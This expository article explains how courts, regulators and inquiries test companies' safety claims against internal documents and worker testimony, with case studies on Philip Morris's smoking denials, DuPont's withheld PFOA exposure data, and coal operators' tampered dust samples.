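# Testing companies' safety claims against internal documents and worker testimony

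## What a safety claim is and how outsiders get the evidence to test it

A safety claim is a company's statement to the public, customers, investors or a regulator that a product, workplace or practice is safe, or that a given safeguard is in place. Outsiders can rarely check such a claim from public information, because most of the evidence is in the company's internal records (messages, studies, error logs, incident lists) and in the memories of the people who did the work. Regulators, courts, public inquiries and sometimes investigators the company lets in have obtained that evidence and compared it with what the company claimed.

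In early 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of the cigarette maker Philip Morris, said on the CBS programme *Face the Nation*, "We do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous" (reprinted in Mother Jones). The journalist Morton Mintz asked him about a British study of 17,000 pregnant women, in which smokers had more stillbirths, underweight babies and infant deaths. According to *The Lawrence Summers Memorial Award* in Multinational Monitor (2000), Cullman knew of the study and replied that "some women would prefer having smaller babies." A federal judge found in 2006 that Helmut Wakeham, the company's vice president for research, had given Cullman information that contradicted his denial that cigarettes were hazardous two years before the broadcast. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), cited that finding as direct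 evidence that an executive had knowingly told the public something untrue.

### Four kinds of claim

Few claims are as easy to test as Cullman's, and much depends on what kind of claim the company made.

A claim about a measurement, such as the tar yield of a cigarette or the dust level in a mine, is the easiest kind to prove false, because someone can repeat the measurement or find the original. It can also be accurate but misleading. Cigarette makers sold "light" and "low tar" brands based on machine-measured yields. Their own researchers knew that smokers of these brands compensate for the lost nicotine by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers, and so take in more tar than the machine measured.

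Companies also claim to have safeguards, such as a guard on every machine, staff review of every complaint, or independent scientists who run the research. These claims can also be proved, because a working safeguard leaves rosters, logs and budgets. The cigarette manufacturers funded their research on secondhand smoke through the Center for Indoor Air Research. Evidence at trial showed that they had jointly created the center to coordinate that research "with the appearance of independence."

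An investigator can test whether a person making a prediction ("the new filter will reduce disease") believed it and had the basis that the words implied. The prediction itself is neither true nor false when the person makes it. US securities law takes a roughly similar approach. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. However, a 1995 statute shields many forward-looking statements from private investor suits if meaningful warnings accompany them.

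Some safety claims are vague praise, such as "safety is our highest priority". Lawyers call this puffery, and US courts usually dismiss suits that rest on it, reasoning that no sensible buyer or investor would rely on such vague words. Context can change the outcome. If a company says it puts safety first "and therefore stops the line whenever an alarm sounds", it has added a safeguard claim, which can be checked against the alarm log.

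Puffery cannot support a fraud claim because fraud law covers only material statements, those on a subject that would matter to a reasonable person making the decision. The appeal court held that a statement on a subject important to the buyer is material whether or not the buyer would believe it. It therefore rejected the cigarette makers' argument that their denials were immaterial because everyone already knew smoking was dangerous and nobody would have believed them.

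### The steps of the test

Courts, regulators and inquiries follow different procedures, but a sound test of a safety claim has six steps. The tobacco litigation includes an example of each.

1. Fix the exact words, the speaker and the date. The cigarette makers argued that in denying addiction they had merely kept to an older, narrower scientific definition of the word. But industry representatives had testified that nicotine "did not cause addiction or dependence," and with the second noun on record the quarrel over the first no longer helped them.
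2. State which records would exist if the claim were true, and do so before looking. In a company that honestly regards a hazard as an open question, one would expect to find scientists arguing about it. William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified to never having talked with a colleague there who said that smoking does not cause disease.
3. Obtain the records, and ask what is missing from them. Every set of documents that reaches an outsider carries some selection: what it contains may not be typical of all that exists. The trial judge found that the cigarette makers had suppressed documents and research, both to keep the truth from the public and to avoid or limit their liability in court.
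4. Establish who knew what, and when. The most useful item is a contemporaneous document, made at the time and before any dispute, with a named recipient. In 1977 a Philip Morris lawyer sent Cullman a "warning" that research which several of the companies had sponsored had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema.
5. Hear the company's explanation. The manufacturers said that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had approved the word "light". The appeal court checked. In a 1966 letter the agency had allowed factual statements of tar and nicotine content, and nothing that implied a lower health risk.
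6. Grade the result, claim by claim. The trial judge found against the companies on seven parts of the alleged scheme. She also ruled that the government had failed to prove that they deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

A claim should be graded "unproven" if the records neither support nor contradict it. If they contradict it, the claim may be false, misleading or an honest mistake. It is false if the facts at the time contradicted its words. It is misleading if its words are accurate, or nearly so, but leave the audience believing something untrue. The appeal court treated such half-truths as fraud when the speaker intended to create the false belief. A claim is an honest mistake if the speaker believed it.

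Telling a lie from an honest mistake requires evidence of what the speaker knew or believed. In the dispute over secondhand smoke, tobacco companies pointed out that there was no scientific consensus on the danger before the US Surgeon General's 1986 report, and called their denials good-faith opinion. The appeal court replied that the lack of consensus did not matter if the companies themselves knew their denials were false. In 1980 a Philip Morris scientist had reviewed a paper reporting airway damage in exposed nonsmokers and found "little to criticize." The Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, publicly claimed that a 1981 study linking secondhand smoke to lung cancer contained a statistical error. The trial judge found that the institute knew at the time that the error did not exist.

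An honest mistake is a defence to fraud, but the FTC can act against a deceptive advertisement without proving intent. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

### Ways of getting the evidence

| Route | Who can use it | What it can compel | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The parties to a lawsuit | Relevant documents, written answers, sworn depositions | Court order, then sanctions |
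| Subpoena | Courts, litigants, many agencies | Documents or testimony, including from people outside the suit | Court order, then contempt |
| Civil investigative demand | Agencies such as the FTC, before any suit | Documents, written answers, testimony | The agency asks a court to enforce it |
| Workplace inspection | Safety inspectors | Entry, samples, sight of required records | A warrant; for US mines, an injunction |
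| Section 21 notice | The chairman of a UK statutory inquiry | Testimony, written statements, documents, objects | Prosecution or a High Court order |
| Congressional request | Members and committees of Congress | Nothing by letter; documents and testimony by committee subpoena | Contempt proceedings, for a subpoena |
| Leak | Anyone who receives it | Nothing | No remedy |
| Invitation | Investigators whom the company admits | Nothing beyond the agreement | The investigator can withdraw and explain why |

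Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, usually uncovers the most internal evidence, but it is slow. *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, the U.S. Department of Justice's history of its case, dates the complaint to September 1999 and the start of the trial to September 2004. In between, a special master helped settle disputes over discovery. Seeking evidence abroad slows the process further. The government wanted a deposition, sworn testimony outside the courtroom, from Nicholas Cannar, a former head of the in-house legal department at British American Tobacco. The American judge sent a formal request to the Australian courts in October 2002. Cannar and the company challenged the resulting subpoena at two levels of court, and government lawyers took his testimony in a closed session in Sydney in June 2004.

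A civil investigative demand lets an agency get evidence earlier, when it has a suspicion but has not filed a lawsuit. The public usually learns little until the agency files a complaint or announces a settlement. Inspectors can see the workplace itself, and US law lets them question workers in private. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that an employer may insist on a warrant. Mines are an exception, because Congress authorized inspections there without a warrant.

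In the United Kingdom, a government minister can set up a public inquiry under the *Inquiries Act 2005*. Section 21 lets the chairman require people to give evidence in person, provide a written statement, or produce any document they hold or have a right to possess. The chairman rules on any objection that a demand is unreasonable, and must weigh the public interest in getting the information. According to the Act's official notes, inquiry panels usually ask informally first, and the vast majority of people comply. *Disclosure to a public inquiry*, a guide by the law firm Hill Dickinson, describes the usual alternative to a section 21 notice, a "Rule 9 request" for a witness statement and accompanying documents. An inquiry establishes facts and makes recommendations, but it cannot rule on civil or criminal liability.

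Letters from members of Congress carry political weight but are not legally binding. A committee can follow them with a subpoena, and Congress can also publish the documents it holds. In August 1995, four years before the government sued, the Congressional Record (1995) printed internal Philip Morris memos, including an account of a study in which volunteers smoked cigarettes with added nicotine salt.

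Leaks often come first and guide inquiries through official routes, but the leaker chooses what to take, and the recipient cannot demand the rest of the file. A company that invites investigators in also controls what they can see and for how long, and it often has some say over what they publish. But invited investigators may see systems in operation and talk to staff while events are fresh, which litigants seldom get to do. Outsiders have examined some AI developers this way.

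### The rules that govern the evidence

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers in court as proof of what it asserts. US courts ordinarily exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. Applied strictly, that would keep out nearly every internal memo, but two of the Federal Rules of Evidence let such documents in. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a statement that an employee made about a matter within their job, while they still held it, is not hearsay when the other side offers it against the company. A company cannot use this rule to introduce its own reassuring memos. Rule 803(6) admits routine business records, such as dust readings or injury logs, if someone with knowledge made them at or near the time and keeping them was regular practice. A business relies on such records itself, so it has reason to keep them accurate. A judge can still exclude a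 record that looks untrustworthy, and a report that a company writes with a lawsuit in mind may not qualify. English civil courts admit hearsay more freely and then decide how much weight to give it.

Legal privilege prevents outsiders from obtaining some documents. It protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a company cannot hide a test result by sending it to its lawyers. In the United States, the privilege also does not apply if the client sought the advice in order to commit a crime or fraud. A memo is not privileged just because it has a lawyer's name on it, and one of the most damaging documents in the tobacco case was a confidential memorandum by a company's general counsel. Section 22 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* applies the same limits to UK inquiries, so the chairman cannot demand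 evidence that a civil court could not require.

How strong the evidence must be depends on the proceeding. In most civil suits the claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not. Some US states require "clear and convincing" evidence for fraud, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An appeal court does not try the facts again, so a ruling upheld on appeal has not had its facts proved a second time. The court leaves a trial judge's finding in place unless the finding is clearly wrong, even if the appeal judges would have decided otherwise.

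None of these rules helps if the company has destroyed the records. US judges can fine a party, exclude its witnesses or, where the destruction was deliberate, tell a jury to assume that the lost material was unfavourable. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to twenty years in prison. In July 2004 the judge in the tobacco case found that eleven Philip Morris executives "at the highest corporate level" had violated her order to preserve documents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, she barred all eleven from testifying and fined the company $250,000 for each, $2.75 million in all. Losing these witnesses just before trial may have hurt the company more than the fine, which was small for its size. In England and Wales, anyone who intentionally conceals or destroys a relevant document during an inquiry faces a fine or up to 51 weeks in prison under section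 35 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*, as originally passed.

Preservation orders come only after a dispute has begun, and many occupational diseases take decades to appear, so US law sets a separate rule for records of workers' exposure to hazards. These exposure records include air samples, tests for a chemical in blood or urine, and safety data sheets. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, introduced long-term preservation in May 1980 with *Access to Employee Exposure and Medical Records* (1980). The current text, OSHA's *Access to employee exposure and medical records* (29 CFR 1910.1020), requires employers to keep each exposure record for at least thirty years, and most medical records for the length of employment plus thirty years. The thirty-year rule also covers any analysis that uses exposure or medical records, so an employer may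 not keep the data and discard the study that interpreted them.

Workers, former workers and their unions can ask to see the exposure records, and an employer that cannot produce them within fifteen working days must explain the delay. OSHA inspectors have a right to prompt access. The rule has gaps. Employers need to keep laboratory worksheets for only one year if they keep the results, the methods and a summary. They may delete trade secrets from the records they hand over if they give notice. A different agency regulates mines. The rule also doesn't require employers to create records, so an employer that never measured exposure has nothing to preserve under this rule.

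### United States v. Philip Morris

The tobacco case is the fullest comparison any court has made between public statements about safety and internal documents. The government alleged a conspiracy that began in 1953, when the heads of five cigarette companies met to plan a response to public worry about smoking. In January 1954 the industry published a full-page newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", and for more than forty years it maintained that the link between smoking and lung cancer was an open question. The government sued under a federal racketeering statute, which required it to show repeated mail or wire fraud. It therefore had to prove that the statements were deceptive and that the companies intended to deceive.

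Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury for nine months. The record contained live testimony from 84 witnesses, written testimony from 162, and almost 14,000 exhibits. In a later opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2016), she counted over 4,000 findings of fact in her 2006 ruling and called the evidence "overwhelming."

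Judge Kessler took one subject at a time and established what the companies knew before turning to what they said in public. The section headings that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids extracted in *Judge Kessler's Findings* follow that order. On nicotine, a heading about the companies' awareness of addiction precedes one about their denials. The contrast between what the companies knew and what they said is often stark. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug," but in 1994 a Tobacco Institute official told a television audience that there was "no chemical addiction." Scientists at Reynolds described the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes as "now well established," and 28 years later a Reynolds press release called the link between smoking and disease "an open controversy."

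The case relied on testimony as well as documents. A memo rarely shows how people inside the company reacted to it, but Farone could describe their reactions. He said that when Philip Morris executives discussed the science, they asked how the company should respond and did not dispute that the evidence was valid. Because the memos and the testimony were independent sources, each corroborated the other. On appeal, the companies left many of the underlying findings unchallenged and argued about what a judge could infer from them.

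Philip Morris and its parent company called the ruling "not supported by the law or the evidence", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The appeal court upheld most of it in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. The penalties were light compared with the findings because an earlier appeal ruling had barred the government from recovering the companies' profits. Kessler ordered corrective statements and public depositories for the industry documents disclosed in litigation. The corrective advertisements ran in 2017 and 2018, after years of further appeals, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

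### Whose knowledge counts

In the nicotine pair, a lawyer at one company wrote the 1963 memo, and an official of a trade body spoke on television 31 years later. Even inside a single company, the scientist who knows a product is dangerous and the executive who calls it safe are usually different people. This makes it hard to say whether a company lied when nobody who made the statement knew it was false.

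The manufacturers' first argument in their *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants* was that Kessler had wrongly based intent to defraud on the companies' "collective knowledge." They said she had combined what many employees knew and held it against a speaker who might have known none of it.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit largely agreed with them on the principle. A corporation acts only through people, so its intent to deceive has to be the intent of the particular people who "made, ordered, or approved the statement." Facts known to different employees may be combined to establish what the corporation knew, but wrongful intent cannot be pieced together in the same way. The judges called themselves "dubious" of a theory of collective intent but left the question undecided, because Kessler had also relied on reasoning they accepted.

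That accepted reasoning is an inference from a pattern. A company repeatedly reaches a conclusion in its research and acknowledges it in internal memos, and then its chief executive or someone of similar rank publicly states the opposite. A judge may infer from this that the speaker knew, even without proof that any particular memo reached them. Knowledge so widespread shows at least reckless disregard for the truth, which was enough for fraud in this case.

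The inference that the speakers knew about the research was strong for tobacco because the research concerned the companies' main product and shaped their strategy, and because most of the speakers were chief executives, vice presidents or heads of research. Kessler thought it "absurd to believe" that such people did not know. The inference would be much weaker for a company with many products, where one team's worrying result may never have left that team. In that case, an investigator needs evidence connecting the record to the speaker, such as a distribution list, a briefing note or a reply.

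## DuPont's withheld exposure records on PFOA

Several of the chemical company DuPont's most important internal memos on PFOA name their recipients, so outsiders can trace who learned of the hazard and when. PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid), which the company called C8, is a synthetic chemical used in making Teflon. Over four decades, DuPont's staff tested it on animals and measured it in workers' blood and neighbours' tap water. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) brought a case in 2004, the two sides argued about what the measurements meant and whether DuPont should have reported them, but hardly about their accuracy.

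DuPont bought PFOA from 3M and began using it in 1951 at its Washington Works plant outside Parkersburg, West Virginia. PFOA entered the blood of workers in the Teflon area. The plant also released it into the air and the Ohio River, and dumped water containing it in landfills, from which it seeped into the groundwater. According to the Vermont Department of Health's *C8 Health Project summary*, tests in 2002 found it in six local water supplies. PFOA barely breaks down, and the human body takes about four years to get rid of half of it, so small daily doses build up.

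### Animal and liver tests before 1981

In 1961 Dorothy Hood, DuPont's chief of toxicology, reported that chemicals closely related to C8 enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses, and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care". By 1970 the company's Haskell Laboratory had found C8 itself "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1979 two dogs died two days after swallowing a single dose.

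In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared 39 internal documents, including these reports, with the published science. They conclude that companies knew of the toxicity forty years before public health researchers did. The early tests can't support a conclusion that strong, because a dose that kills a dog shows that a chemical is poisonous but is little evidence of how traces of it in drinking water affect people over many years.

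DuPont also had test results from its own workers. In 1978 its physician, Y.L. Power, was "disturbed" to find borderline liver results in 60% of 31 exposed employees. Raised liver enzymes were nearly four times as common among staff who worked near Teflon as among other staff. The company then had two laboratories run the samples. The laboratories' results were correlated, but each used a different normal range. DuPont adopted the wider range and concluded internally that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a work-related problem. However, a wider range lowers the number of abnormal results among exposed and unexposed workers alike, so it cannot by itself explain the gap between them.

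In a 1980 communications memo that 3M and DuPont shared, staff compared C8's toxicity to table salt's. This comparison is hard to reconcile with Haskell's finding, repeated a year earlier, that C8 was highly toxic when inhaled. Some of the evidence was public by then. 3M's medical director published a study that year reporting fluorochemicals in the blood of 3M workers, and said they had caused no ill effects.

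### The births of 1981

On March 23, 1981, 3M told the EPA that C8 had scarred the eyes of rat fetuses in one of its studies. Two days later, DuPont's medical director, Bruce Karrh, told a colleague, C. De Martino, in *Ammonium Perfluorooctanoate (FC-143) C-8 Compounds* (1981), and copied three others. He counted about 50 women at the plant with possible exposure, five of them pregnant or probably pregnant. Two Haskell scientists visited 3M and judged the study valid, and a DuPont (1981) memo reported their conclusion to about a dozen managers and scientists. The company moved women out of the Teflon area and began testing their blood.

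The results fill a one-page table on eight women. One baby born that April had 0.055 parts per million (ppm) of PFOA in the umbilical cord blood, compared with 0.078 ppm in the mother's blood. This was the first direct evidence that PFOA passes from mother to fetus in humans. Two of the seven babies born by that summer had eye defects, one of them "unconfirmed". A DuPont epidemiologist, William Fayerweather, had calculated that two malformations in ten births would be significantly above the national rate of about two facial malformations per thousand births.

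The table is weak evidence that PFOA caused the defects. Of the two mothers whose babies had defects, one had 0.048 ppm in her blood, a lower level than in three of the mothers of healthy babies. The other had 2.5 ppm, the highest level on the page, but DuPont measured it when her child was over two years old. A proper study of workers' pregnancies would have been more informative. DuPont planned one in April but had put it on hold by July 22, without recording a reason in the status report.

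That chronology comes from EWG (2003), a letter by the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy group that had asked the EPA to investigate DuPont. The letter also includes evidence in DuPont's favor. By February 1982, four new animal studies, two by DuPont and two by 3M, had found no eye defects. DuPont's staff blamed the original result on the way 3M had prepared the tissue, and in March women were free to return to the Teflon area.

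Gaber and colleagues write that DuPont did not tell its employees about the birth defects. But EWG quotes a staff notice of April 9, 1981, in which the company disclosed that two exposed workers had given birth to babies with reported defects. The company also advised women with raised PFOA levels in their blood to see a doctor before becoming pregnant. The workers therefore received at least a partial account, while the EPA heard only about the rats, and that information came from 3M.

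### Tap water and the company's own limit

In 1984 DuPont tested tap water from a store in Little Hocking, Ohio, and found 0.8 and 0.6 parts per billion (ppb) of PFOA. The local water association did not learn of this until 2001. The company kept sampling, and at a meeting on September 11, 1991, staff recorded 0.7 to 3.9 ppb in home taps around Lubeck, West Virginia, and 2.4 ppb in a new public well 2.7 miles from the plant.

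That same year DuPont settled on a drinking water limit of 1 ppb, which it called a community exposure guideline. According to the case papers that the EPA (2013) put online, the limit dates to June 6, 1991, though DuPont said that the June figure was provisional and that it adopted the guideline the following February. The Little Hocking results, which predate the limit, were below it, and the highest Lubeck reading was almost four times the limit. Both the readings and the limit are DuPont's own, so comparing them requires no toxicology. In June 1991, DuPont staff considered reporting the water results to the EPA and decided against it.

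A year earlier, in February 1990, DuPont had sent the EPA a waste-site investigation plan that mentioned C8 in the Lubeck wells. According to the EPA's lawyers, the agency rejected the plan as deficient, and DuPont left the mention of C8 out of the version it submitted in December.

In a 1991 draft press release, DuPont claimed that C8 "has no known toxic or ill health effects in humans at concentration levels detected". The claim was close to accurate, since nobody appears to have studied the people who drank the water, but it was misleading because readers would assume that somebody had. In 2000 the Lubeck water utility told its customers about the chemical and passed on DuPont's assurance that the company had data showing that its guidelines were protective.

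### How the records came out

Robert Bilott, the lawyer for the Tennant family, who had sued DuPont in 1998 over PFOA waste dumped on their land, obtained the documents through discovery. He sent copies to the EPA on March 6, 2001, almost twenty years after the cord blood test. The agency later based its charges on these and other documents it had received late.

| Record | Date of samples or study | EPA received it | Sender |
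|---|---|---|---|
| Cord blood of a worker's baby | 1981 | March 2001 | Bilott |
| Tap water near the plant | 1984–1991 | March 2001 | Bilott |
| Three inhalation studies on rats, using other perfluorinated chemicals | 1997 | December 2004 | DuPont |
| Blood of ten neighbours with private wells | 2002 | December 2004 | DuPont |
| Blood of twelve residents, 15.7 to 128 ppb | 2004 | September 2004 | Bilott |

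For comparison, the EPA put the average level in Americans' blood at about 5 ppb.

### The duty to report and DuPont's defence

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The company need not report information it knows the agency already has. Under guidance from 1978, companies had fifteen working days to report and were not to wait for conclusive proof. Unlike the fraud in the tobacco case, failing to report under section 8(e) is a violation even without intent to deceive.

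In July 2004 the EPA charged DuPont with withholding the cord blood result and the water data. It also charged the company with violating a waste permit, under which the agency had asked in 1997 for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont had sent some but left out the cord blood result. The charge over that result concerned the passage of PFOA into the fetus, which DuPont had measured, so the EPA did not have to show that the chemical had caused the birth defects.

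DuPont argued that the cord blood result added nothing important. It had given the EPA data in 1982 showing that PFOA crosses the placenta in rats, and its expert, Jonathan Borak, testified in writing that any knowledgeable toxicologist would have expected the same in humans. The EPA's expert, David Gray, replied that PFOA is a large, electrically charged molecule, which a toxicologist would not expect to cross so readily. Borak was right that one reading from one birth cannot establish a rate, but the agency had no other human data on the question, so even a single reading was worth reporting.

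DuPont said that 3.9 ppb of PFOA in the water posed no risk, citing a scientific panel with EPA members that had judged 150 ppb safe to drink for a lifetime. It also argued that the EPA had waived its right to bring the charge. In the 1990s DuPont had joined an EPA amnesty programme, under which companies searched their files for unreported studies in return for limited penalties. It had declared 1,380 studies and paid the maximum penalty of $1 million. The final 1996 agreement contained a waiver for some environmental data, and the two sides disagreed about which years the waiver covered.

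In March 2005, Administrative Law Judge Barbara Gunning declined to rule on the water and permit charges without a full hearing. She said she had "great difficulty making sense of" the waiver. She was more critical of the idea that a company may decide for itself which facts are relevant to an agency's request and leave out the rest without saying so, which she compared, using another judge's image, to trusting a fox to count the hens.

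DuPont settled before the hearing. In December 2005 it agreed to pay a penalty of $10.25 million, the largest the EPA had ever obtained in an administrative case, and to spend $6.25 million on research and school science projects. The settlement covered eight alleged violations. The theoretical maximum for the cord blood charge alone was $183.8 million, counted daily over nearly twenty years. The EPA explained the lower penalty by citing the risk of losing. The maximum would have dropped to $16.6 million if a judge had counted only the last five years, or to $6.1 million if the judge had found that the omission did not directly disrupt the agency's work. The EPA might have recovered nothing on the water charge.

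DuPont settled "without admitting any guilt or liability" (Los Angeles Times, *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*), and no judge ever decided whether it had broken the law. A spokesperson said the company had read the reporting rules differently from the EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). In its formal answers, however, DuPont had admitted many of the underlying facts, including that the plant had released PFOA into the air and the river, that the chemical builds up in people, and that the company's 1997 reply had not expressly mentioned the cord blood.

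A duty like this relies on the company to judge privately whether a result is serious enough to report. Enforcement may improve that judgement. The EPA noted a significant increase in reports from industry after it filed the case.

### The independent check

None of this showed whether the water had made anyone ill. Residents had brought a class action against DuPont, and under the settlement the two sides jointly chose three epidemiologists to find out. Tony Fletcher, David Savitz and Kyle Steenland became known as the C8 Science Panel. In 2005 and 2006, a related project collected questionnaires and blood samples from about 69,000 people who had drunk the contaminated water.

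Most of the panel's eleven studies depended on how much PFOA people had carried in their blood in earlier decades, which nobody had measured. The panel estimated it from the plant's emissions, a model of how the chemical moved through air and water, and each person's past addresses. It then checked the model against the 2005–2006 blood tests and found a correlation of 0.69, which is good but leaves about half of the variation between people unexplained. It confirmed reported illnesses from medical records. The panel had no comparison group with exposure as low as the general US population's, a weakness Steenland (2020) acknowledges in *Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health*.

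The panel declared a "probable link" if a connection between PFOA and a disease was more likely than not. *Science Panel Reports and Findings*, from the residents' law firm, Hill Peterson Carper Bee & Deitzler, lists the six conditions for which the panel had found a probable link by October 2012: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high blood pressure caused by pregnancy, and high cholesterol. Claims Journal (2012) reported that the panel found no probable link for many others, including stroke, asthma, lupus and multiple sclerosis. Members of the class could sue only over the linked diseases. More than 3,500 personal injury claims eventually settled for a total of $670.7 million.

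### What the internal records had established

Before the panel reported, DuPont's files contained strong evidence of exposure and much weaker evidence of disease. Staff knew that PFOA stayed in workers' blood, that it had crossed at least one placenta, and that tap water contained more of it than the company's own limit allowed. Some of their warnings about disease proved accurate. In 1990 a DuPont laboratory linked PFOA to testicular tumours in rats, and in 2003 a DuPont mortality study, which the company filed with the EPA but did not otherwise publish, found more kidney cancer than expected. The panel did not confirm other warnings. Its six conditions do not include birth defects, which were the reason for moving the women in 1981, or liver disease, although the liver was the first organ DuPont's toxicologists worried about.

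If DuPont had reported promptly in 1981 or 1991, the EPA would have had a reason to test the residents, and perhaps to start a study like the panel's many years earlier. The agency would not have learned from those reports that PFOA causes kidney cancer.

Selection also limits what the documents can show. Gaber and colleagues analysed 39 documents gathered by Bilott, DuPont's opponent in court, and they acknowledge the small number as a limitation. When DuPont sent the EPA 41 boxes of PFOA material in late 2004 and early 2005, the agency found that it already had most of the contents and identified only three studies in the boxes that DuPont should have reported. But DuPont chose what went into the boxes, so they do not clear the company. Together, the two collections suggest that DuPont disclosed a great deal but withheld some of the most important results.

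Investigators have to approach withheld records differently from false ones, such as the dust samples that some coal companies faked. They must discard a false measurement and may never learn the true value. DuPont's numbers were usable as soon as they surfaced, and the EPA later relied partly on information from the settlement when it issued drinking water orders around the plant. But checking the records a company has handed over will not reveal that others are missing. An investigator has to ask for the whole series of samples and compare what the company told its managers, its workers and its regulator.

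### The legal position in 2025 and 2026

Washington Works now belongs to Chemours, which DuPont spun off. In August 2025 a federal judge ordered Chemours to stop discharging unlawful levels of pollutants from the plant into the Ohio River. In June 2026 Chemours reached a settlement worth at least $450 million with the federal government over discharges of PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA, in West Virginia and two other states. The settlement does not resolve DuPont's liability for past violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450 million* (2026).

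DuPont and its former subsidiaries have also settled with states. On August 7, 2026, a judge approved New Jersey's settlements with DuPont and 3M, worth up to $2.5 billion, Bilott's law firm, Taft, reported in *Federal Judge Approves $2.5B In New Jersey PFAS Settlements* (2026). In September, DuPont and its spinoffs agreed to pay North Carolina $590 million, according to Law360's *DuPont, Spinoffs Ink Historic $590M PFAS Deal In NC*. Further cleanup claims are possible because a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's listing of PFOA as a hazardous substance on August 18. The listing lets the agency make polluters clean up the chemical or pay for the work, according to Chemical Processing's *Court Upholds EPA's PFOA, PFOS Superfund Designation*.

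## Coal companies' dust samples and miners' testimony

Coal companies submitted their dust samples on schedule, but miners disputed whether the samples were genuine. DuPont, by contrast, had made accurate PFOA measurements and withheld some of them from its regulator. Each dust sample was in effect a claim about how much dust was in the air miners breathed on a given shift. For decades, miners told doctors, reporters and investigators that many of the samples were fake. In 1991 the US government accused the operators of 847 mines of tampering with their samples, but it lost the case.

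The dust causes coal workers' pneumoconiosis, or black lung, an incurable disease in which scar tissue gradually stops the lungs from absorbing oxygen.

### How mines sampled their dust

The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 limited the dust in mine air and required mine operators to test for it. From 1972 the limit was an average of 2.0 milligrams of respirable dust (particles fine enough to reach the deep lung) per cubic metre of air. A stricter limit applied where the dust contained more than 5% quartz, a form of silica. In August 2016 the government lowered the general limit from 2.0 to 1.5 milligrams.

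For each sample, a miner in one of the dustiest jobs spent eight hours wearing a pump about the size of a brick. The pump drew air through a device that removed the larger particles and then through a filter in a sealed plastic cassette. The mine operator mailed the cassette to a laboratory of the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), where technicians weighed the dust. Underground mines had to take these samples on five consecutive days or shifts every two months.

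Only the company and its contractors handled the cassette until it was mailed. At Rochester & Pittsburgh Coal, which had 13 mines, technicians delivered the pumps each morning. Donald Eget, the head of the company's dust laboratory, collected the pumps from the afternoon and night shifts. His assistant, Shawn Houck, removed the cassettes, and Eget inspected them and noted each filter's appearance in a logbook before the cassettes went to the mailroom.

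Miners told Gardiner Harris and Ralph Dunlop, reporters at the Louisville *Courier-Journal*, about ways of cheating at each stage. The newspaper published their five-part series in April 1998, and a magazine later reprinted the lead story as *Dust, Deception and Death* (Harris and Dunlop, 1999).

| Stage | What the rules required | What miners said happened |
|---|---|---|
| Handing out pumps | Miners in the dustiest jobs wear them | Contractors dropped pumps off after the crew had gone underground, and managers ran them in fresh air or outside the mine |
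| During the shift | The pump runs for eight hours of normal work | Miners switched pumps off, put them in lunch pails or hung them where the air was clean |
| After the shift | The operator leaves the filter alone and mails it | Superintendents weighed the samples, voided heavy ones and made the miner wear the pump daily until one passed |

Some samplers faked dust samples instead of collecting them from a mine's air. In 1995 a court convicted a Kentucky dust-sampling contractor, Connie Prater McKinney, and a co-worker of doctoring tests for five mines. They had put the samples in coffee cans of coal dust and shaken the cans until the samples held the right amount, so a regulator looking for suspiciously clean filters would have missed them.

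### White centers on the filters

In 1983 Robert Thaxton, an industrial hygienist at MSHA, blew air backwards through 25 to 50 cassettes to see whether this could remove dust. The air left a white circle in the middle of the filter. Six years later a technician in his office opened a cassette from Peabody Coal and saw a similar circle, lined up with the cassette's opening. MSHA called the marks "abnormal white centers" and in August 1989 began looking for them on every filter that mines sent in.

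By March 19, 1990, the agency had found about 3,900 filters with the mark, or 6.5% of the samples received. The next day it officially notified operators that it would no longer accept such filters, and afterwards fewer than 1% of samples had the mark. In April and June 1991 the agency issued about 4,700 citations, and the total later rose to around 5,000. The 847 cited mines belonged to more than 500 companies, according to Time's *The Curse of Coal*. The agency proposed about $6.5 million in penalties and alleged that every cited filter "resulted from an intentional act". Consolidation Coal, then a DuPont subsidiary and among the companies with the most citations, denied tampering and said it would contest the citations.

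Nobody had seen the operators blow through the cited cassettes, so the government argued from patterns in the samples. It reasoned that accidental marks should turn up everywhere, but about 1,300 of 2,677 mines had none, and at some mines more than 40% of samples had them. The timing also looked incriminating, because the marks became rare just as operators learned that MSHA would reject samples that had them.

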